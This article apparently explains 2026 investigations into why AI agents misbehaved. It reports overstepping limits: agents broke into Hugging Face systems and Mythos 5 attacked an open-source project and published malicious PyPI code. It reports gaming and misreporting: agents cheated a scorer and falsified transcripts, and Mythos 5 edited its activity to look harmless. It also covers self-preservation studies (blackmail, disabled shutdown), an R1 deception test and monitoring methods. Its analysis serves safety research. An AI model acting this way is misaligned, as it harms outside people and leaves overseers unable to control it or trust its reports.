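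Activity on the board before the attack fits this account. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of it was part of large joint projects to make cheating look legitimate. An agent calling itself PHASEONE[big] coordinated much of this work and sent out hundreds of assignments. The same effort led agents to search for Hugging Face credentials, because they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked.

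Wijk and colleagues also had their AI analysts classify the reasons that agents gave in their chains of thought. They chose the 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
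| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These totals hardly separate the two explanations, since nearly all the agents showed an interest in the scorer and nearly all showed an interest in solutions or records. The analysts also picked a main motive for each agent, which was interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. That split is uncertain too, because an agent might want the records of other runs to learn about the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

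The agents' next actions give some further support. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ones running its test, and told other agents to look for a link. After they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

On balance, the scorer explanation looks right for the July attack, mainly because the agents already had the flags. But the investigators have sometimes put it more strongly than their evidence allows. Their report says the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a statement from METR and Redwood that calls this "the main reason" without a hedge. OpenAI's description may fit earlier events better, such as one in May,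 when an agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for a file that its task required and that it couldn't get elsewhere.

### Did the agents know they were doing something wrong?

The transcripts give clearer evidence of whether agents knew they were exceeding their task than of why they did it. Wijk and colleagues had their analysts check between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that they were exceeding it. Agents that knew this and carried on were misaligned rather than mistaken about what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

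Agents on the board received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings. This training might explain why the agents were so willing to help each other, but an agent that writes that the user hasn't authorized an action can hardly be confused about what the user wants.

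Some agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another found that it could send email from a computer the agents had taken over, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agents never sent the email.

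Investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One decided that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Another thought it had no way to report anything, but didn't look for one.

### How far to trust the transcripts

These agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and at least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the record. Investigators therefore can't trust the transcripts as readily as they would normally trust a flight recorder.

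Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. These entries show an agent running one command when something else had happened. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their AI analysts missed several cases, and they can't rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two accounts are compatible only if those logs differ from the transcripts that the outside investigators read, and neither account establishes whether they do.

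A search found no attempts by the agents to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One agent questioned whether its thoughts were logged. The agents also wrote openly about cheating the scorer, which they would be unlikely to do in text meant to deceive it. In this incident, the chain of thought may therefore be less subject to deliberate forgery than the list of actions.

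Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had reset, and some stopped early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They didn't look closely at what agents submitted at the end of their runs, though those submissions would have been useful evidence of what the agents had been trying to achieve.

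The AI analysts are probably a bigger problem. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it an innocent-sounding label. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that, because the other agents had approved, the first analyst might have exaggerated how worrying it was.

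GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed. An unnoticed lie would matter most for claims that something was rare or absent. A person can fairly easily check a quotation once an analyst has found it, but would have to read an enormous amount of text to confirm the analysts' report that agents seldom tried to deceive humans.

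OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it let the investigators quote no more than 30 passages from the chains of thought. They had to paraphrase the rest, and readers outside OpenAI can't check the paraphrases. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also say they considered how the report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders, but they stand by their findings. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents, though Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended vulnerability.

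### Stated reasons and real ones

The records are very good evidence of what happened and in what order. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The investigators could often follow a discovery from the agent that posted it to the agents that read and used it.

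The records show that about 20% of the agents active on the board were involved in the attack before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board, but this may be weak evidence of their motives, since an agent that runs for longer has more chances to come across it.

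It is much harder to tell from a transcript whether an agent acted for the reason it wrote down. The figure of 97 out of 100, for example, covers only agents that joined the attack. If nearly all the agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain why some joined and others didn't. Wijk and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two groups, which would have been difficult to make with so few agents staying out.

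A rival explanation would account for much the same text. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Such a model might join whatever its peers were doing and, because the board was full of talk about the scorer, mention the scorer when it explained itself. Some transcripts read a little like this. Agents often took a role in the attack without much thought about whether it would help with their own task, and Wijk and colleagues say many had no clear idea how the attack would achieve their goal.

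The agent that vetoed the email objected that the message would be unwanted contact with a real person outside the test environment. Yet it went by the name 38148C and was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first used them to extract data. Concern about harm to outsiders may have caused the veto, but it hadn't prevented the break-in, so the agent's stated principle explains at best part of its behaviour.

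Separating these explanations would require changing something and observing how the agents respond. OpenAI has run one such experiment, using a new test based on ExploitGym. It found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. This shows that the agents' surroundings strongly affect their behavior, but it doesn't show which motive was at work in July.

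A more direct test would be to add one sentence to the original task telling the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If their belief about the scorer drove the attack, agents that had calculated their flags should submit them and stop. If they still attacked Hugging Face, peer influence would seem a better explanation. OpenAI could try this with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about one in twenty of the agents involved ran on Sol, and the model behind the rest is unavailable.

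## Replaying an incident with parts of it changed

If the model still exists, investigators can put it back in the recorded situation, change something they suspect caused the behaviour, and see how often the model still behaves that way. This is a black-box method, so it works on any model they can send text to.

When researchers in model forensics replay an incident with parts of it changed, they mostly want to find out whether a model that did something alarming made a mistake or was misaligned. They have used the method mainly on scenarios they built themselves, which they can run as often as they like. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published replays of a real incident.

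### How a replay works

Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, an easy maths test and then asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious. R1 had good reason to say yes, because a file of notes contained a confession, supposedly written by an earlier copy of R1, that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

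The investigators first read the chain of thought for hypotheses. R1 seemed to share the earlier copy's objection to weapons, but it also wrote things like "We are the same model, so we must be consistent". It was also possible that R1 simply didn't think the question covered the notes file.

The next step is to find a prediction that separates the hypotheses. If R1 thought the file was irrelevant, it should also answer "no" when the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. It did so in only one of 86 runs, which rules that idea out. Who had tampered with the test should affect R1's answer a lot if R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self, but not much if it was acting on its objection to weapons.

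Aditya and Gerson therefore made a counterfactual edit, a deliberate change to one element of the situation. They replaced the earlier copy with a whistleblowing developer and ran the model many more times. R1's rate of deception fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most.

Such comparisons need many runs because the model's replies vary by chance. The margin of error on a measured rate is about twice the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the rate and n is the number of runs. A rate of 65% measured over 100 runs could be nine points too high or too low.

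A successful edit can have more than one explanation. R1 may have trusted a note from itself more than a note from a stranger, although it expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%. Aditya and Gerson also resampled R1's reasoning. When R1 wrote a sentence about the earlier copy's identity, they discarded it and had R1 write another. Deception fell to 33.0%, a drop about a third as large as the one from changing who had tampered with the test. This suggests that these sentences had some influence, but that R1 could apparently act on the same consideration without stating it.

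### Kimi K2.5 and the funding email

When a behaviour has several causes, investigators have to combine edits. In another of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, the open model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that the main client was a government agency in Myanmar that used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email.

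| Change to the scenario | Runs in which Kimi warned the investors |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Say that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Add a legal assessment to the review | 56% |
| Say that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Delete a sentence about the workflow being automated and rarely checked | 51% |
| Remove the ethical content, so that the product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
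| Remove several of the main factors together | about 3% |
| Replace the surveillance with something mundane | 0% |

Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of these partial changes, but Kimi still warned investors in about a third of runs. The warnings nearly disappeared only when the researchers removed several reasons at once.

Some causes showed a clear effect only after the researchers had removed others. Moving the company to Sweden made little difference in the original scenario, or after they had removed several other reasons (18% to 13%). When they also removed a cue that the email was misrepresenting the business, the move to Sweden cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

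When any one of several reasons can be enough for a model to act, the effect of removing one depends on which others remain. Suppose a model has two independent reasons to warn someone, and either alone would lead it to do so in 80% of runs. With both, it stays silent in only 4% of runs. Removing one reason lowers the warning rate from 96% to 80%, and then removing the other lowers it to zero, although the two are equally strong. An investigator who tested each reason separately would see only the drop from 96% to 80% and conclude that neither mattered much.

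Kimi's account of its motives was a poor guide to their strength. When the researchers required it to write a note justifying each change to the email, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the runs where it gave a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet telling it that investors faced no risk lowered the warning rate by only 11 points, while removing the ethical content lowered it by 30. Kimi's answer changed when the researchers asked it to rank its motives instead. It most often put human rights first, which fits the effects of the edits to the scenario much better.

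Aditya and Gerson also changed who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. Aditya and Gerson infer that Kimi was mainly protecting people who might lose money if they acted on incomplete information, since a model that simply objected to the surveillance would presumably have told the regulator more often.

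It is hard to call ethics the strongest cause without qualification, because replacing the investors with landlords lowers the rate by 54 points, far more than removing the ethical content does. An email to a landlord is an odd place to disclose such a thing, which shows that a ranking of causes is a ranking of the particular edits someone tried.

### Mistake or misalignment

Kimi's warnings to investors may have been a good thing. When an action is harmful, investigators need to find out whether the model was mistaken or misaligned. A mistaken model should stop once its misunderstanding is corrected, whereas a misaligned one can be expected to carry on and might try to hide what it did.

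Some alarming behaviour has turned out to be fairly innocent when tested this way. Models working through maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction not to, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

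A similar reversal occurred with models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs with a prompt that included an instruction to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed someone.

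The shutdown result is much more reassuring, because clarifying an ambiguous instruction eliminated the behaviour, whereas the blackmail rate was still high, at 18%, after Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction. That instruction encouraged the model to think about threats to its goals, but it didn't call for blackmail, which the model came up with itself. The edit shows that the original 86% rate greatly exaggerated how readily Claude would blackmail someone unprompted, but it doesn't show that Claude misunderstood what people wanted.

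Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that worked around a blocked commit in 13% of runs, is a harder case. The earlier edits suggest that it was avoiding effort and didn't mistakenly believe it should leave the errors alone. It is unclear whether it also knew that the user would disapprove. In its reasoning, it sometimes claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's, which could be sincere or a rationalisation.

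To test whether Kimi was trying to hide the workaround, the researchers let it choose how much of its work somebody would review. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would reveal it. If Kimi was trying to hide it, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after using the workaround than after fixing all the errors, but it did not.

*Model Incrimination* treats this as weak evidence of innocence. Kimi may have recognised the choice as a test, failed to see that the narrow review would protect it, or been willing to cut corners but unwilling to hide it. The last possibility is a problem for the test, because a model can knowingly disobey without hiding it. So even a clear result would have been better evidence of whether Kimi was deceptive than of whether it was misaligned in the researchers' sense.

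### The attack on an open-source project

AISI faced these questions after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. It was running seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

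In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, a type of supply-chain attack. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

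AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so the models weren't running the way they do for the public. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't be the full explanation, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

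Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and stated in its reasoning that they were simulated. If it believed this, the mistake was understandable, because it was taking part in an exercise on a simulated network.

### What happened when the target was clearly real

To test this explanation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers generated such a summary, edited it and let Mythos 5 continue from there for up to 50 turns. The replays had no internet access, and another AI model made up realistic responses to Mythos 5's actions.

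They first removed misleading wording, for example by changing "personas" to "people". Then they added up to 16 clarifications, including that the connection went to the live public internet, that the maintainers weren't among the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues count preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action as continuing. But when asked directly, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once the summary included about four clarifications.

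The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told Mythos 5 to undo what it had already done to the maintainers. It still attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 attacks to three is far too large to be due to chance. The explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5, while information about who would get hurt had made no measurable difference.

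This is strong evidence against a simple mistake. If a false belief about the maintainer had driven the attack, correcting it should have made the attack less common. But this doesn't show that Mythos 5 knowingly attacked a real person every time. It gave its answers in separate runs, where a question had drawn its attention to the maintainer. In the runs where it attacked, it often didn't mention the possibility of harm. Across the models tested, 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

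Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its wish to finish the task influenced what it concluded about the facts. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers it cited a file in the project that contains instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. In 12% it cited the date being 2026, although that was the correct date. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

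All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would presumably produce some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as an attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The researchers had another model, Opus 5, assess what Mythos 5 had seen during each attack. In 18 of 25 runs, Opus 5 judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence favoured a link in only one run.

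Anthropic reran incidents from its own tests. It also describes recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning about whether the internet was real.

To see whether this behavior was limited to one model in one strange situation, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Later Anthropic models almost never did. When Mythos 5 didn't try, the main reason in its chain of thought was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account, so it might attack in more than 60% of runs if attacking were easier.

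### Why a replay can mislead

An edit can change more or less than the investigator intends. When the ethical content was removed from the funding scenario, Kimi's written justifications no longer mentioned human rights, but 26% of them still cited ethics in some form. The 35% in the table therefore isn't quite the rate at which Kimi would warn investors if it had no ethical concerns.

Aditya and Gerson found a stranger example in a version of the scenario where the surveillance helped a government relocate people for building projects. A general assurance that everything was lawful lowered Kimi's rate of warning from 62% to 33%, but an assurance that cited specific laws lowered it only to 46%. If both edits worked by convincing Kimi that everything was legal, the more detailed one should have worked at least as well. The researchers don't know why it didn't.

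The Mythos 5 replays have a similar problem. The edited summary still contained the model's earlier plan, which listed the malicious code among its ranked next steps. Mythos 5 may have kept attacking partly because it was following a plan it had apparently made itself, much as R1 went along with the earlier copy of itself. An obvious way to check is to keep the clarifications and delete the plan. The 100 new challenges are somewhat reassuring, because they began with a summary of failed attempts at the task and Mythos 5 still usually went on to attack an outsider. But they can't show how much the plan contributed in the replays.

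Even a clean edit shows only that something affects behaviour, and different motives could explain the same effect. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports a study of this kind with over 600,000 runs of 23 models in 11 environments. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and measured how often the models did things their operators wouldn't want. Six factors were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. Examples include whether humans were monitoring the model and whether their aims conflicted with its own. The other six included the date and explicit instructions to behave well.

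About half of the changes in behaviour came from the strategic factors, although AISI points out that choosing other factors might have changed the split. A conflict between the model's goals and the humans' raised the odds of bad behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. We would expect this from a model that pursues its goals against people, but AISI notes that mentioning a conflict may just draw the model's attention to the opportunity to misbehave. More runs would measure the effect more precisely but would not help us decide between the two explanations.

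The model may also realise it is in a replay, which can bias the results in either direction. It may attack more freely than it would in the real world if it thinks nothing around it is real, or behave better if it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

This seems to be a fairly small problem for Mythos 5. It considered whether its tool results were simulated in 9% of the replays. In the 100 challenges, it raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident for a similar reason. The later Anthropic models that hardly ever attacked were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so it is unclear from these results how much of the improvement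 would remain if they believed the situation was real.

The problem will probably get worse as models become better at spotting tests. A badly designed scenario can also mislead researchers when the model suspects nothing. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya report many ways scenarios can be contrived. For example, a researcher who never removed that one instruction from the blackmail prompt would have greatly overestimated how often the model resorted to blackmail on its own.

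### Should several methods agree?

Researchers in model forensics accept most of this. They reply that several experiments should agree, and Aditya and Gerson want those experiments to use methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

The funding study provides two kinds of evidence that Kimi warned investors to protect them. After Kimi had warned investors in 70 runs, the researchers asked whether it had wanted to protect them or to use them to hold the company to account, and it chose protection every time. That answer alone would be weak evidence, because Kimi readily endorsed motives when asked. But Kimi also gave far fewer warnings to reporters and regulators, who could have held the company to account but had no money at stake. Its readiness to endorse motives would not explain that difference.

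Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence when they share a weakness. A model's chain of thought, its answers to questions and its written justifications are all its own accounts of itself, so a model that rationalises may do so in all three. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the chain of thought and on direct questions, and that it is unclear how to verify either. Their finding that Mythos 5 kept attacking however much they told it about the maintainer is better supported than their explanation of why, because the finding doesn't depend on Mythos 5 describing its motives honestly.

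Their explanation for the motivated reasoning is even more speculative. They propose that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they call their evidence relatively indirect.

It is also unclear how much agreement between methods should be enough. Researchers could find out by trying the same methods on pairs of models that behave alike for different, known reasons, and counting how often the methods agree on the wrong reason.

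## Reading the model's activations during real incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while it was testing the models' hacking ability. Six weeks later, after its researchers had also read the models' activations, it published a different explanation of why the models had done so.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a secret string (the flag). Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

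### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the episodes "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test around the model. According to the paper, the models believed the prompt, "arguably reasonably", and mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise.

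The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. An internal research model, the newest of the three, recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic thought this pattern might mean that more advanced models respond more appropriately, but wanted more tests before saying so with confidence.

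Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found the three incidents the next day. Its evidence about what the models believed came from their chains of thought. Some of that text already raised doubts about the explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the issuers of the security certificates and partly because the date was in 2026. Anthropic reported all this in July, but hadn't yet tested whether the belief affected what Mythos 5 did.

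Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced a deeper analysis. Anthropic published the results on 9 September and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, which were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

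Anthropic still considered the misconfiguration the proximate cause and saw no sign that any model had pursued a goal outside its task. It had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, but has examined it in less depth.

### What Mythos 5 did

The Mythos 5 run, which lasted 1,881 actions, worried Anthropic most. By action 30 the model had reached the internet using credentials it found in the exercise. It also found a document showing that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software is published. Mythos 5 decided to register the name itself, upload malicious code and wait for the target to install it.

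This took a long time because PyPI required an email address and the email providers required a phone number. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number and tried to use credentials for payment processors. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked and published the package.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package within an hour, before PyPI took it down. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

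### The evidence against an honest mistake

Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run separately, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly took the output as a sign that it was on the real internet in about 1% of cases, described the output as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

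Some of that gap is legitimate, because the prompt gave Mythos 5 a good reason to expect a simulation and the fresh copies hadn't read it. Suppose Mythos 5 started with a 1% chance that the internet was real and then saw an output ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds would rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, so a simulation would still be the sensible conclusion. But a second independent output of the same strength would bring the probability to about 50%, and a third to about 91%. The outputs weren't fully independent, since a very elaborate simulation would produce many of them together. Even so, a model that was updating properly should have changed its mind, or at least run some tests, at some point in 1,881 actions.

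Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model uploaded the package. Twice during the run, the software replaced the older part of the record with a summary. After the second replacement, the figure jumped back to around 40%, though the replacement had changed only the text the model was reading and nothing about the internet.

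The answers also depended on who might read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would see, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%.

The replays were the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The researchers replayed the incident from action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. This raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. At action 58, before it had done anything harmful, that rate was between 74% and 89% in every version. If Mythos 5 had been willing to attack only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack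 less common.

When the researchers added a line to the latest tool output stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the July account was partly right, because Mythos 5 wouldn't attack a target it had just learned was definitely real. But it was still reckless, because it would attack a target it had just said was probably or possibly real.

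Timing may partly explain why one line worked here when 16 clarifications failed to stop Mythos 5 in AISI's replays of its own incident. Anthropic's researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this decline a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. In AISI's replays, the model could keep working for many turns after reading the clarifications.

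### How to read a belief from activations

These experiments show that Mythos 5's stated belief was poorly justified and had little influence on its actions, but not whether the statement was sincere. Mythos 5 may have convinced itself that the internet was simulated, or it may have kept representing the internet as real while writing the opposite, and the transcript could be the same in both cases.

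Researchers might be able to tell them apart by reading the model's activations. A replay is a new run that may differ from the original. If researchers instead feed the recorded transcript back through the same model, it recomputes essentially the same activations as during the incident, so they can study the episode itself.

Anthropic used two tools for this. The template lens, or T-lens, scores how much an activation resembles the average activation preceding a given word. To get a score for "perhaps", researchers gather many passages containing the word, record the model's activation just before it each time, and average the results. They can then compare any activation from the incident with that average. A high score means the model was in a state like the one that usually comes before "perhaps", even if it went on to write something else. The tool is simple, but each score covers only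 a single word, so a high score for "perhaps" doesn't show what the doubt was about.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, gives much more detail. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. A sparse autoencoder compresses the input into a short list of features, while an NLA compresses it into a paragraph of ordinary English. An investigator can read the paragraph directly instead of working out what each feature stands for.

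An NLA can confabulate, or make fluent but false statements about an activation. Its paragraph may be good enough to rebuild most of the activation and still contain a false sentence. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to a concept when both tools point to it.

### What the activations contained

The T-lens gave high scores to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of the token positions in sentences where Mythos 5 said, without visible hedging, that its environment was simulated. The rate in a matched control was 8.2%.

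Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 had an NLA description indicating that something was real, although the surrounding text didn't question the simulation. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page run by Stripe, a payment company, and entered a test card number. The NLA description was of a real Stripe page that had just loaded. At another point, Mythos 5 assumed the exercise must include a source of cryptocurrency for players, while the NLA description was of a real, funded wallet.

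The researchers also applied the NLA to Mythos 5's answers to questions about whether it was doing any harm. They took 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and searched the NLA's descriptions for signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". An NLA can describe the same activation differently each time, so they ran it five times and counted an answer only if at least ten of its tokens showed these signs in at least three runs. 103 answers, or about 4%, met this standard.

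| Reading | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: words of uncertainty, in sentences calling the environment simulated (T-lens) | 11.6% of positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| Mythos 5: "this is real", in actions that mention a simulation (NLA) | 44 of 234 | None reported |
| Mythos 5: stable signs of rationalisation, in answers denying harm (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 | None reported |
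| Internal research model: stable signs of rationalisation, in answers where it carried on (NLA) | 10 of 210 | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

The T-lens result is the only one for Mythos 5 with a control. The difference is small, at 34 extra positions in every 1,000, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. The result also fits a sincere belief quite well, since a model that thought it was 90% likely to be in a simulation might well be in a state close to "probably" when it wrote that it was in one.

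The figure of 44 in 234 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA produces such descriptions by mistake. Suppose that each action contains 100 tokens and that the NLA wrongly mentions reality at one token in 500. If the errors are independent, about 18% of actions would contain at least one, close to the 19% that Anthropic found. The token count and error rate here are invented, and the true error rate may be much lower. One could measure it by running the same model through an exercise that really is sealed off from the internet and counting how often the NLA's descriptions include "real".

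The word "real" is also ambiguous. Someone testing a website might call a checkout page real because it works and isn't an error message. That meaning could account for the Stripe description and perhaps the wallet. It fits another of Anthropic's examples less well, where the NLA described a database as "real" and "internet-accessible" while Mythos 5 was writing about the simulation's package index.

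Even an accurate description of this kind might not describe a belief. The transcript was full of genuine certificates and working websites, so the activations very likely contained some trace of them. But a model can carry information it doesn't use, as with the rudeness feature in the sofa example.

Anthropic itself offers an innocent explanation for the rationalisation signals. In those answers, Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued the attack afterwards. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just paraphrase the text. Requiring three of five runs to agree protects against random NLA errors, but an NLA that consistently paraphrases the text would still meet that requirement.

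Anthropic says the white-box results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems about right, though it may slightly overstate the evidence from the 44 actions.

### The internal research model

The internal research model is a useful comparison because it seriously considered whether its environment was real. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It then scanned nearby addresses, decided that the machines there were targets for other contestants, and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated company.

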